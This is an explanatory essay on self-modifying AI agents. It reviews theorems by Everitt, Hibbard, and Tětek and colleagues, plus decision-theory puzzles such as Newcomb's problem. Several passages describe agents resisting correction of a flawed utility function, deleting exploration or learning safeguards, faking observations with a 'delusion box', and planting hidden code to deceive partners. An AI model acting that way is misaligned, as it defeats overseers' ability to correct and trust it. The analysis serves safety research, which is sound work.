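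Under the theorem, the agent may still rewrite itself into any program that acts equally well, such as one that prefers a different move when two moves are equally good. Penalising every rewrite would have been a simpler way to make the agent safe. Everitt and colleagues preferred not to do this because some rewrites are useful, such as one that saves computing time without changing behaviour, and it may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only those.

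### What Hibbard had already proved

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved a similar result for an agent whose policy chooses both an action and the next policy. His Proposition 4 states that the optimal agent never changes its policy if it requires a strict improvement to do so. A strictly better policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation. But the original policy is defined as choosing the best available action and next policy after every observation, so no other policy can be strictly better.

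Hibbard's result depends largely on the strict-improvement condition, which requires the agent to stay as it is whenever there is a tie. Ties are where the ignorant agent goes wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents, since he showed that at least one optimal policy leaves itself alone. They showed that a realistic agent is safe however it breaks ties, which is more useful for anyone worried about safety.

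Hibbard also assumed a constant discount factor, under which the passage of time alone never reverses a preference between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. An agent with the hyperbolic discounting that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger language models would have a reason to rewrite itself. In the earlier example, such an agent plans to wait 18 months for $1,500 but will change its mind after a year and take $1,000. If it foresees this, changing its discounting now serves its present preferences, because its successor will then wait.

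### How much does Theorem 16 show?

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological" because the agent maximises the same quantity they use to measure its performance. That quantity is based on the agent's first utility function and takes into account every change the agent makes to itself. The paper's more informative result is that two other natural definitions of the agent's goal fail, even with perfect optimisation.

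The theorem also has demanding assumptions:

- The agent optimises perfectly. Its first policy must be exactly optimal, so the proof does not cover an agent that is only nearly rational.
- The agent knows what each rewrite will do. It picks a successor knowing how that successor would act in every situation, whereas a real agent would have to predict this from the code. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.
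- Utilities and beliefs are modification-independent. They depend on the agent's actions in the world and on what it observes, but not on how its program has changed. An opponent who could read the new program and play differently because of it would break this assumption.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches. Suppose a chess-playing agent opened its first game by moving the king's pawn. It may then adopt a successor that plays terribly whenever its records show that it opened that game with the queen's pawn. Its records will never show that, so the successor will always act optimally in use. But developers who tested it on an invented history could see it fail badly.

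The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the evidence it relies on. The realistic chess agent will not change its utility function to return 1, but it might reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened. Its unchanged utility function would give those false reports a high score.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau modelled a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations. An agent that values reward can program the box to always report a reward of 1. They showed that it will do so once it believes the box exists with probability greater than 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner, where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations also used the box. Only an agent that valued learning about its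 environment had a reason to avoid relying on it.

Hibbard's remedy was to define utility by what the agent's model implies about the world instead of by its observations. In one of his examples, the agent can observe a switch and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next value. It averages 0.875 points per step if it watches the switch, but 0.5 if it feeds itself false observations, because it then loses track of the switch. It therefore prefers to keep watching. Hibbard then asked whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function so that it would be content with false observations, and answered in Proposition 4 that it would not.

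Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can overwrite the agent's program, which Hibbard's proposition excludes. In the simplest case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always sets the observed reward to 0. The original agent can get a reward of 1 at every step by using the box, so it can lose reward only if something replaces its program. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. The agent keeps its original utility function and acts rationally, but its behaviour has little to do with the task its designers gave it.

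### The cost of a stable goal

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's initial utility function captures what the developers want. If it doesn't, the theorem's guarantee becomes a problem, because a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct the mistake.

Suppose the delivery robot's developers set its utility to the number of parcels it delivers and forget to subtract the broken ones. The robot drives fast and delivers 50 parcels a day, of which 20 are broken. The developers then propose a new utility function that counts only intact parcels. The robot would then slow down and deliver 40 a day, all intact. This change would raise the intended utility from 30 to 40 but lower the robot's current utility from 50 to 40, so the robot has a reason to prevent the correction.

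The same reasoning can undermine safeguards that developers build in from the start. For example, developers might plan to replace the robot's utility function regularly as the robot learns what customers want. A realistic agent judges each replacement by its current function, so it would prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning. The developers could instead write one fixed function that scores deliveries by what customers turn out to want. Learning would then help the robot score well, so it would have no such reason to stop.

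An agent that could edit itself might also remove the random actions that developers build in to make it explore, because these actions usually lower expected utility. The agent with the dogmatic prior stayed in the depot because it was 99% sure that leaving led to hell. Random actions would eventually take it outside and show it that it was wrong. But by its own beliefs they are almost certain to ruin it, so it would delete them first if it could. The rewrite would be perfectly rational given its beliefs, and the agent would never discover its mistake.

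### Could an agent rationally change its final goal?

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects the reasoning behind goal preservation, which he calls the finality argument. He admits that some quick objections to it are inconclusive. For instance, people sometimes change what they live for, but defenders of the argument can reply that those people never had a single, well-defined goal.

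Totschnig's main objection is that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world, so what the goal means may change as the agent learns. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that tries to make as many paper clips as possible and uses up the whole universe as material. The AI might question whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it, and its answer could determine whether it consumes the universe at all. He argues that a technical specification would not settle the matter for good, because it would use terms such as "metre" that depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, a request to collect phlogiston, which chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would puzzle anyone today.

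Totschnig also argues that learning can change whether the agent accepts its goal. A general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it found valid, whatever goals its developers had given it. He considers this argument incontrovertible.

The objection about meaning does not affect Theorem 16. The theorem's utility function assigns a number to every history of actions and percepts, so it contains no words for the agent to reinterpret. New evidence changes how likely the agent thinks each history is, but the numbers stay the same. However, nobody knows how to write such a function for a goal like serving humanity. Hibbard's design lets developers describe things in ordinary terms, such as the health of a particular person, and the agent then looks for matching parts of the model it has learned.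 He accepts that the match may change as the model develops, or that the agent may find no match. Such an agent could keep the same utility function for ever and still do things its developers never expected, so Totschnig is right that a stable goal may give them little control.

Totschnig's argument about validity is weaker. Suppose the chess agent concludes that nothing justifies caring about chess. It still has to decide whether to drop the goal, and if it is realistic, it will judge that option by the chess rewards it expects. By that measure, dropping the goal is a mistake. The agent would drop it only if its utility function had given weight to having justified goals from the start. Totschnig could reply that a truly intelligent agent would not work like this. He may be right, but he would then be describing an agent that doesn't maximise a fixed utility function, and the theorem doesn't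 apply to such agents.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) also finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a completely rigid idea of a paper clip, but she doubts this proves that there couldn't be one. She expects developers to build systems that change their utility functions, partly for the more practical reason that no agent has a perfect model of the world. An agent that would never choose an action it expected to change its goals might therefore still choose one that did. The chess agent might install what it believes is a faster way of searching for moves and overwrite part of its utility function in the process.

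## Can it be rational for an agent to make itself irrational?

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents assumes modification-independence, an assumption that fails if a customer, a thief or another machine can read the agent's program and react to it. The agent may then do better by changing itself so that it will later act against its own interests. Philosophers had already described people in this position.

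### A drug that defeats a threat

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit adapted a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show he is serious. If the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

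Taking the drug was rational because it was the man's best option, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit (2001) calls this combination rational irrationality. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, he describes the man beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that these mad acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit replied with a slightly different case, in which the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, because the benefit comes entirely from the robber's knowledge of the man's state.

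An agent that can edit its program can make itself irrational without taking a drug. Suppose thieves threaten to smash a delivery robot unless it opens its locker. The robot is worth £5,000 and the parcels £100, so it opens the locker every time, and with ten threats a year it loses £1,000. It could rewrite itself so that it never opens the locker under threat. Thieves who read the new program would leave it alone. If one careless thief every ten years threatens it anyway and smashes it, the average loss is £500 a year. The rewrite therefore saves £500 a year on average, even though the robot will one day sacrifice £5,000 to protect £100.

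### The toxin puzzle

The robot benefits from what others believe it will do, a feature the philosopher Gregory Kavka isolated in a 1983 puzzle. In Somers's (2010) retelling, *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, a billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.

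Getting $1 million is worth a day's illness, so you want to intend to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you can really intend to.

Kavka assumed that the billionaire detects intentions perfectly. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, assumed a fallible lie detector instead, and put the accuracy of current methods at 70% to 80%. If the detector is right 75% of the time, someone who sincerely claims to intend to drink the toxin can expect $750,000, and a liar can expect $250,000. The intention therefore adds $500,000 to the expected payoff, which is still worth far more than a day's health. The best choice under Wapner's model was an action he considered irrational, and he concluded that the model was useless to a rational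 player.

A program can form the intention by adding an instruction to drink at three o'clock, but it must also be unable to delete that instruction at one in the morning. If the program contains a plan to delete it, anyone who reads the program at midnight will see that it won't drink. The agent has to bind itself, as philosophers call it, by giving up the ability to change its mind. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares binding to turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan.

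### Constrained maximisation

Promises raise the same difficulty. Suppose two companies' robots could agree to rescue each other's stranded parcels. Each rescue lowers the rescuer's payoff by 2 and raises the other robot's by 5, so if both keep the agreement, each gains 3. But a robot whose parcels have already been rescued does best to break its promise, because it then gains 5 instead of 3. If the other robot can read its program and predict this, they will make no agreement and both will get 0.

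In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier recommended constrained maximisation. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with partners it expects to keep them too, even when breaking one would benefit it more. Two robots that are constrained maximisers and can read each other's programs each get a payoff of 3.

An agent would do even better by appearing trustworthy while planning to cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, meaning that others can often see their intentions. We can use the robots to calculate how translucent an agent must be. If a constrained maximiser detects a cheat with probability *q* and refuses to deal with it, the cheat gets an average of 5 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 3 if *q* is above 40%. This calculation leaves out what honest robots lose to the cheats they miss, which would matter if there were many cheats.

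According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive others, although Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument needs it. A program that others can inspect may fit the argument better than a person does.

### Newcomb's problem with a rewrite

In Newcomb's problem, the other party is a predictor. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose its predictions are 99% accurate.

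Decision theorists disagree about what to do, because they disagree about what the probabilities in an expected utility should measure:

- Causal decision theory weighs outcomes by what the action would bring about. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both always yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
- Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by how likely they are given that the agent takes the action. Taking one box is strong evidence that it is full, so it has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent takes one.
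- Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure that the predictor has also modelled. The agent picks the output that leads to the best result, so it takes one.

Now suppose a causal agent learns about the boxes in advance and can rewrite itself to take only the opaque box. Whether it should do so depends on when the predictor reads its program. In the table, *x* is the average amount the agent believes is already in the opaque box.

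| When the predictor reads the program | Value of staying a two-boxer | Value of becoming a one-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| After the rewrite | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Before the rewrite | *x* + $1,000 | *x* |

If the predictor has not yet read the program, the rewrite causes it to fill the box, so a causal agent has an excellent reason to become a one-boxer. The rewrite pays as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. But if the predictor has already made its prediction, the rewrite can't affect the contents of the box and only costs the agent $1,000.

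The successor's policy therefore depends, rather oddly, on when the predictor read the agent's program. If the agent rewrites itself at noon, the successor will take one box if the predictor read the program at 1 p.m., but both boxes if the predictor read it at 11 a.m. In the second case, the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives the extreme case of a prediction made before the agent was born, where no commitment can help a causal decision theorist.

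A commenter on Krueger's post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* claimed that causal agents build successors that follow something like functional decision theory. In the post, Krueger credits the researcher Jessica Taylor with a point that limits this claim. A causal agent would want to switch to updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, but it can't, because it would have to have been updateless all along. The successor acts like a functional agent only towards predictors that read its program after the rewrite.

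### Evidential agents have reasons to rewrite themselves too

Evidential agents also do badly, but in different cases. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Its choice is then no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the million out, so the agent would do better to commit itself to one box before it looks.

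Meacham also discusses a betting case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet it is about to make.

An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whether it hears that it will win or lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So it always backs the Red Sox and can expect to finish $7 down. A causal agent ignores the predictor, which has no effect on the games, and can expect to finish $7 up by always backing the Yankees. An evidential agent that could rewrite itself before the first announcement would commit itself to backing the Yankees.

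An agent that starts with either theory may therefore have a reason to replace it.

### Changing goals to make a promise believable

The agent could also change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI might do this to make its promises and threats believable. They expect an AI to do so only if it predicts a better result by its original utility function. This usually requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

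In their example, an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Once she has been nice, the AI has no further reason to give the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean and the AI gets nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice's kindness adds 10 to the AI's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking the promise subtracts 5, it will prefer to give the reward. Alice can then trust it, and the AI gains 10 − 3 = 7 by its old utility function.

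An agent that commits itself by coming to care about keeping its word will protect its new goals as it would have protected the old ones. It has no reason to look for a way out of its promise, whereas an agent that is merely blocked from breaking a promise still has a reason to find a way round the block.

Alice still has to worry that the AI will trick her, because it would do better to fool her than to change its goals. It might hide a virus that restores its old goals after she has been nice. Miller and colleagues predict that many AIs would therefore work to make changes to their goals verifiable. A successor that had really changed would also search its own code for such a virus, since it would no longer want its old goals back.

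Being unable to lie can also leave an AI worse off. Suppose the AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. Say the AI loses 2 if the fields are raided and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says, and the AI always loses 2. If everyone knows it can't lie, the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, because the AI would have said so if it were strong. The AI then loses the castle half the time, for an average loss of 5.

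Commitments can also conflict. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 and one has visibly made itself unable to accept less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. But if both have done this, neither gets anything.

A series of changes may also leave an agent with goals its original self would have hated. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paper clips and allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks. Each adopts a half-and-half mixture of the two goals because it expects to get more of what it originally wanted. Then a powerful third AI threatens war unless both agree to love thumbtacks and hate paper clips. Giving in is worthwhile by their new, mixed goals because it will produce so many thumbtacks. The AI that originally wanted only paper clips now opposes them, though each of the two changes looked worthwhile at the time. It could have guarded against this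 with a rule never to accept a change that is worse by its original goal, but such a rule could also make its allies trust it less.

Competition could push AIs to change their goals even more. If many equally advanced AIs compete for the resources they need to survive, and the slightest disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to devote almost their entire utility functions to influencing one another. This assumes that the AIs fail to agree on a limit. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals.

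I think the paper's argument depends more on the AI's decision theory than its brief mention of the dispute between causal, evidential and functional decision theory suggests. An AI that follows causal decision theory would have to change its utility function to convince Alice that it will pay. An AI with the same goals that follows functional decision theory might not need to, because if Alice can read its program and work out whether it will pay, it already has a reason to be the kind of agent that pays.

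### Are the successor's actions rational?

If an agent knows before the prediction that it will face Newcomb's problem, and can bind itself to take one box, it should do so. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial. People disagree about whether the successor is rational when it later leaves $1,000 behind.

Parfit holds that the successor acts irrationally, even though creating it was rational. He illustrates this with two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and uses repeated threats to try to enslave the other. The other man protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a careless moment, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, the other man should refuse and die, because acquiring the disposition he is acting on was rational.

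Gauthier accepted this at first, but later required that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had once saved the man's life, so that it had been good for him overall, and that rescuers had just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view still implies that it is rational for the man to die rather than hand over a coconut. If Gauthier instead requires that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting, the man can rationally hand over the coconut. But that change would also make it rational to break any promise that one could break secretly and quickly, and Gauthier's aim was to show that keeping such promises is rational.

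Gauthier also argued, from the case of nuclear deterrence, that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. The philosopher David Lewis had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit sides with Lewis, because the intention makes the policy work and the acts that follow from it are unwelcome side effects, just as burning the manuscripts did nothing to drive the robber away.

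This reply works less well for a program that a predictor has read. The man could in principle have frightened off the robber and left his manuscripts alone. But if the predictor fills the box because the program will output "one box", the same program can't output "both" without a fault or another rewrite. This seems to me the best reason for judging whole programs instead of single actions, as functional decision theory in effect does. The philosopher Edward McClennen similarly defended sticking to a plan that was best when the agent made it.

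People who judge whole programs can also point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists usually reply that if a predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will be rich, and their wealth isn't evidence about who chose well. Meacham traces this reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce. Meacham finds it consistent but unsatisfying, since it won't persuade anyone who doubts that taking one box is irrational.

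Schwarz questions whether one-boxers end up richer. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the opaque box only for agents that would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but those who one-box in the original problem will probably get only $1,000. If the predictor is again 99% accurate, one-boxers can expect $11,000 and two-boxers $991,000. Becoming a one-boxer therefore pays only if the original problem is at least about as common as the Revenge.

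A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that the original problem is much more common, because people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so these situations may not be Newcomb problems. The commenter is probably right that rewards for trustworthiness are more common than rewards for the opposite, but that depends on the agent's surroundings, so it doesn't show that one decision theory is best everywhere.

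Schwarz concludes that the question of whether the bound agent chooses rationally doesn't arise, because the agent is carrying out an earlier decision and decides nothing when it reaches for the box. This fits a program with a fixed instruction to take one box. It fits a successor with new goals less well, since a successor that wants to keep its promises can still weigh its options.

### Is the agent at fault if it cannot bind itself?

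Some philosophers defend standard decision theory by blaming the agent's situation for the bad outcome. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine Satan offering Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have committed herself to stopping after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden. On this defence, Eve's decision theory is sound, and she does badly because she can't commit herself.

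Meacham rejects the defence because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem with more options, and her success there doesn't excuse the theory's result in the original problem. He notes that knowing everything would be useful too, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who lack that knowledge.

Meacham describes an alternative called cohesive decision theory. The agent considers complete strategies, which specify an action for every decision it might face, and ranks them by its initial beliefs and utilities. It then takes the action that the best strategy assigns to its present situation, which is in effect what it would have bound itself to do. Eve could stop at the hundredth piece without having made any commitment or needing willpower. One objection is that she should act on what she believes now. Meacham answers that the strategy already takes new information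 into account, because it can assign different actions to different beliefs.

If causal decision theory is the right way to calculate expected utility, a fully rational agent that meets a predictor before the prediction is made will make itself less than fully rational, but if functional decision theory is right, a fully rational agent has no need to change.

### Which decision theory should developers build in?

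Developers who want to build a rational agent have no agreed specification to work from. The instruction to maximise expected utility does not settle which probabilities the agent should use, and that choice changes what the agent does whenever someone else can predict its actions. But developers write the agent's program before any predictor can read it. A developer who accepts causal decision theory and expects such predictors could therefore install one-boxing from the start, whereas the agent, once deployed, might be too late to make the change itself.

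Training may determine which decision theory an agent acts on without anyone having chosen one. Caspar Oesterheld shows that for approval-directed agents, which try to get the highest score from an overseer, the decision theory depends on how the overseer scores them. In Newcomb's problem, the overseer might score each choice before anyone opens the boxes. If it calculates causally, taking both boxes always scores $1,000 higher, so the agent takes both. If it calculates evidentially, taking one box scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000, so the agent takes one. But if the overseer waits and scores the agent by the money it receives, the score depends on the prediction, and the agent's choice again depends on how the agent itself reasons. Two companies could therefore give their agents the same utility function and still get a one-boxer and a two-boxer, because their overseers scored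 the choices differently.

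## What happens when a nearly rational agent rewrites itself?

Even after developers choose a decision theory, the program they write to apply it will make mistakes. Theorem 16, which Everitt and colleagues proved for realistic agents, covers only an agent whose first policy is exactly optimal. An agent that starts slightly below optimal might stay that close, or it might get worse with every rewrite.

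Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied such agents in the same model, where each action includes a choice of the next policy. They concluded that small errors in what an agent knows do no more damage if it can rewrite itself than if it can't, but that small errors in how it chooses can grow until it loses everything it could have gained.

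### Four ways to be nearly rational

Suppose the delivery robot gets a utility of 1 for each day on which it does its job perfectly and less for other days, down to 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a perfect record from today onwards is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Tětek and colleagues let an agent fall short of full rationality in four ways:

- Poor optimisation: the agent is an ε-optimiser, so its expected utility is at most ε below the best attainable. With ε = 0.01, the robot may settle for a plan worth 9.99.
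- A wrong utility function: at each step, the agent's utility differs from the correct one by at most ε. The robot might value a day at 0.99 when it is really worth 0.98.
- Wrong beliefs: the agent's probability for any set of possible next observations is at most ε away from the correct one. The robot might expect to find a street blocked with probability 10% when the true figure is 11%.
- A wrong discount factor: the agent cares less about the future than it should. It might use 0.9 when its developers would use 0.99.

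In the last three cases the agent optimises perfectly, but by the wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factor.

### How a small loss can grow

Suppose the robot will lose δ at step *t*, meaning that from then on it can expect δ less than the best attainable from its situation. Judged from the first step, that loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ. If the robot is an ε-optimiser when judged from the first step, γᵗ⁻¹ · δ can be at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The robot also cannot lose more than the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This gives Theorem 7 of the paper:

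expected loss at step *t* ≤ min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit doubles about every six and a half steps:

| Step | Largest expected loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 51 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 67 | 10 | 100% |

Suppose the robot makes no mistake today but installs a successor for tomorrow that falls 0.0111 short of the best. Tomorrow counts for nine-tenths as much as today, so the robot falls only 0.01 short when judged from today. That successor can install another that falls 0.0123 short, and so on.

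Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to the limit at every step. Applied to the robot, each day's program makes it either deliver parcels, for a utility of 1, or stay in the depot, for a utility of 0, and then installs the next program. The first 66 programs make it deliver, and all the later ones make it stay in the depot. Judged from day 1, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is just within the permitted 0.01. Judged from day 67, the robot loses all the utility it could still have earned.

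Better planning postpones this only a little. If ε were a hundred times smaller, the limit would reach the maximum at step 111 instead of step 67. The discount factor has a much larger effect. With ε still at 0.01, the limit reaches the maximum at step 9 if γ is 0.5 and at step 918 if γ is 0.99. If ε is zero, the limit stays at zero, which is how Tětek and colleagues recover Theorem 16.

The limit applies to the average over everything the robot might observe, so the robot can lose much more on a particular day. Suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing an unusual road sign on its first day, and if it sees the sign, it installs a successor that does nothing useful. If the sign appears, the robot loses 10 from the second day on. Judged from the start, the average loss is 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.009, which the definition still allows. The paper gives a similar example but mistakenly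 swaps the common and rare observations.

### Errors in what the agent knows

If the robot misjudges the utility of each day by at most 0.01, it misjudges the value of any plan by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. At worst it underrates the best plan by 0.1 and overrates another by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2. It could lose the full 0.2 if a day on the pavement is worth 1 and a day on the road 0.98, but the robot values both at 0.99. It might then always take the road, losing 0.02 a day.

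Wrong beliefs do more damage because errors compound as the robot looks further ahead. If each day's forecast can be off by 1%, a forecast for 50 days ahead can be off by 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percentage points. Discounting reduces the effect, since distant forecasts matter less. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 1.65.

Neither limit rises with time. The robot acts optimally according to its own mistaken utilities and beliefs, so by Theorem 16 it adopts only successors that act equally well according to those utilities and beliefs. Each successor therefore keeps the original error without adding to it.

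A constant limit on the loss can still be high. A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would rather deliver for seven days and then break down permanently than spend seven days in the workshop and deliver forever afterwards, because it values the first plan at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would value them at 6.8 and 93.2. In the worst case, a robot that uses 0.9 when it should use 0.99 loses about 87 out of a possible 100.

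The result for wrong utility functions is also less reassuring for ordinary design mistakes. In an earlier example, developers forgot to subtract broken parcels, so the robot counted 50 deliveries a day when only 30 parcels were intact. If 50 parcels correspond to a utility of 1, the error is 0.4, which allows a loss of up to 8 out of 10. This robot is already bad before it rewrites itself, though rewriting would not make it any worse.

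No discount factor is best for every imperfection. The table keeps ε at 0.01 and compares two of them:

| Imperfection | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor optimisation | Reaches 10 at step 67 | Reaches 100 at step 918 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 99.5 |

A more patient robot takes longer to deteriorate, but it relies on forecasts of the distant future, and its wrong beliefs may make those forecasts worthless. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent with all four imperfections can lose up to the sum of the four limits. Developers can therefore sometimes get a better guarantee by changing the discount factor.

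### How much of the loss comes from rewriting?

According to the paper's abstract, self-modification "may cause exponential deterioration in performance". The proof of Theorem 7 supports a weaker claim, because it never uses the fact that the robot rewrites itself. It uses only the facts that the robot's performance is within ε of the best possible when judged from the first step, and that later losses count for less.

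A program that never changes its code could lose as much as the series of programs above. If its rule is "deliver for 66 days, then stay in the depot", it loses 0.0096 judged from day 1 and 10 judged from day 67.

Fixed agents do better in the paper because Tětek and colleagues assume more about them. In the proof of their combined result, they state that a fixed agent's guarantee stays the same over time, which holds it to ε at every step. They hold the agent that rewrites itself to ε only at the first step. If both agents meet the same condition, the difference between them disappears:

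| Condition on the agent | Largest loss at step 67, fixed program | Largest loss at step 67, program that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.01 of the best, judged from the first step only | 10 | 10 |
| Within 0.01 of the best, judged from every step it reaches | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The paper compares the fixed program in the second row with the self-rewriting program in the first. Within each row, rewriting adds nothing to the loss, and the growth from 0.01 to 10 comes entirely from discounting.

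Rewriting could still matter by moving an agent from the second row to the first. A fixed robot runs the same planner every day, so the planner's accuracy on day 1 is some reason to expect accuracy on day 67. That reason no longer applies once a robot has replaced its planner. The contrast Tětek and colleagues draw is therefore plausible, but it rests on an assumption about how planners behave, and the theorem does not prove it.

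The table also suggests that an acceptance test should judge each successor from the day it takes over. If every successor had to be within 0.01 of the best by that measure, the loss would never exceed 0.01. The robot in the example goes wrong because its later programs don't have to meet this standard.

### When the worst case matters

Anyone who discounts the future as the robot does can ignore the problem, since by that measure the robot never loses more than 0.01. But developers may discount the future less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect record is worth 100 and a robot that stops after 66 days earns about 48.5. Tětek and colleagues point out that developers might introduce a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. Such developers would still want the robot to work on day 67, even though the robot's own discounting gives that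 day almost no weight.

Theorem 7 describes the worst case for poor optimisation. An agent reaches the theorem's limit on loss only if it makes all its permitted error as late as possible, and nothing suggests that ordinary planning mistakes follow that pattern. Tětek and colleagues did calculate average losses for random errors of knowledge. In their examples, the average was 0.05 for a wrong utility function, compared with a limit of 0.2, and about 0.11 for wrong beliefs, compared with a limit of 1.65. They give no average for poor optimisation and list a full probabilistic analysis as future work.

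Tětek and colleagues also keep the assumption that the agent can make any change to itself at any step. They argue that an agent in a complex environment might achieve almost any change given enough time, even if it could make only small changes at first.

The assumption that nobody corrects the agent is harder to accept for a robot that a company can recall. A second part of Theorem 7 shows that if the original program would still be within ε of the best at some later point, restoring it then loses at most ε and may gain a great deal. In the example with the series of programs, reinstalling the first one on day 67 would produce another 66 days of deliveries with no loss. Developers who keep a copy of the original can therefore limit the damage, provided they notice the problem and the robot doesn't stop them. The copy would not help with the fixed program, which stops on day 67 however often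 they reinstall it.

The theorem may be too optimistic in one respect. Like the guarantee for BayesExp, it compares the agent's performance only with the best possible from its current situation, so a robot stuck in a trench it cannot escape has a measured loss of zero.

An agent that knew it was prone to mistakes might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, but they doubt the knowledge would help much in their model, because the agent's reasoning about its own mistakes would be subject to the same errors.

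### Rewrites that outgrow the data

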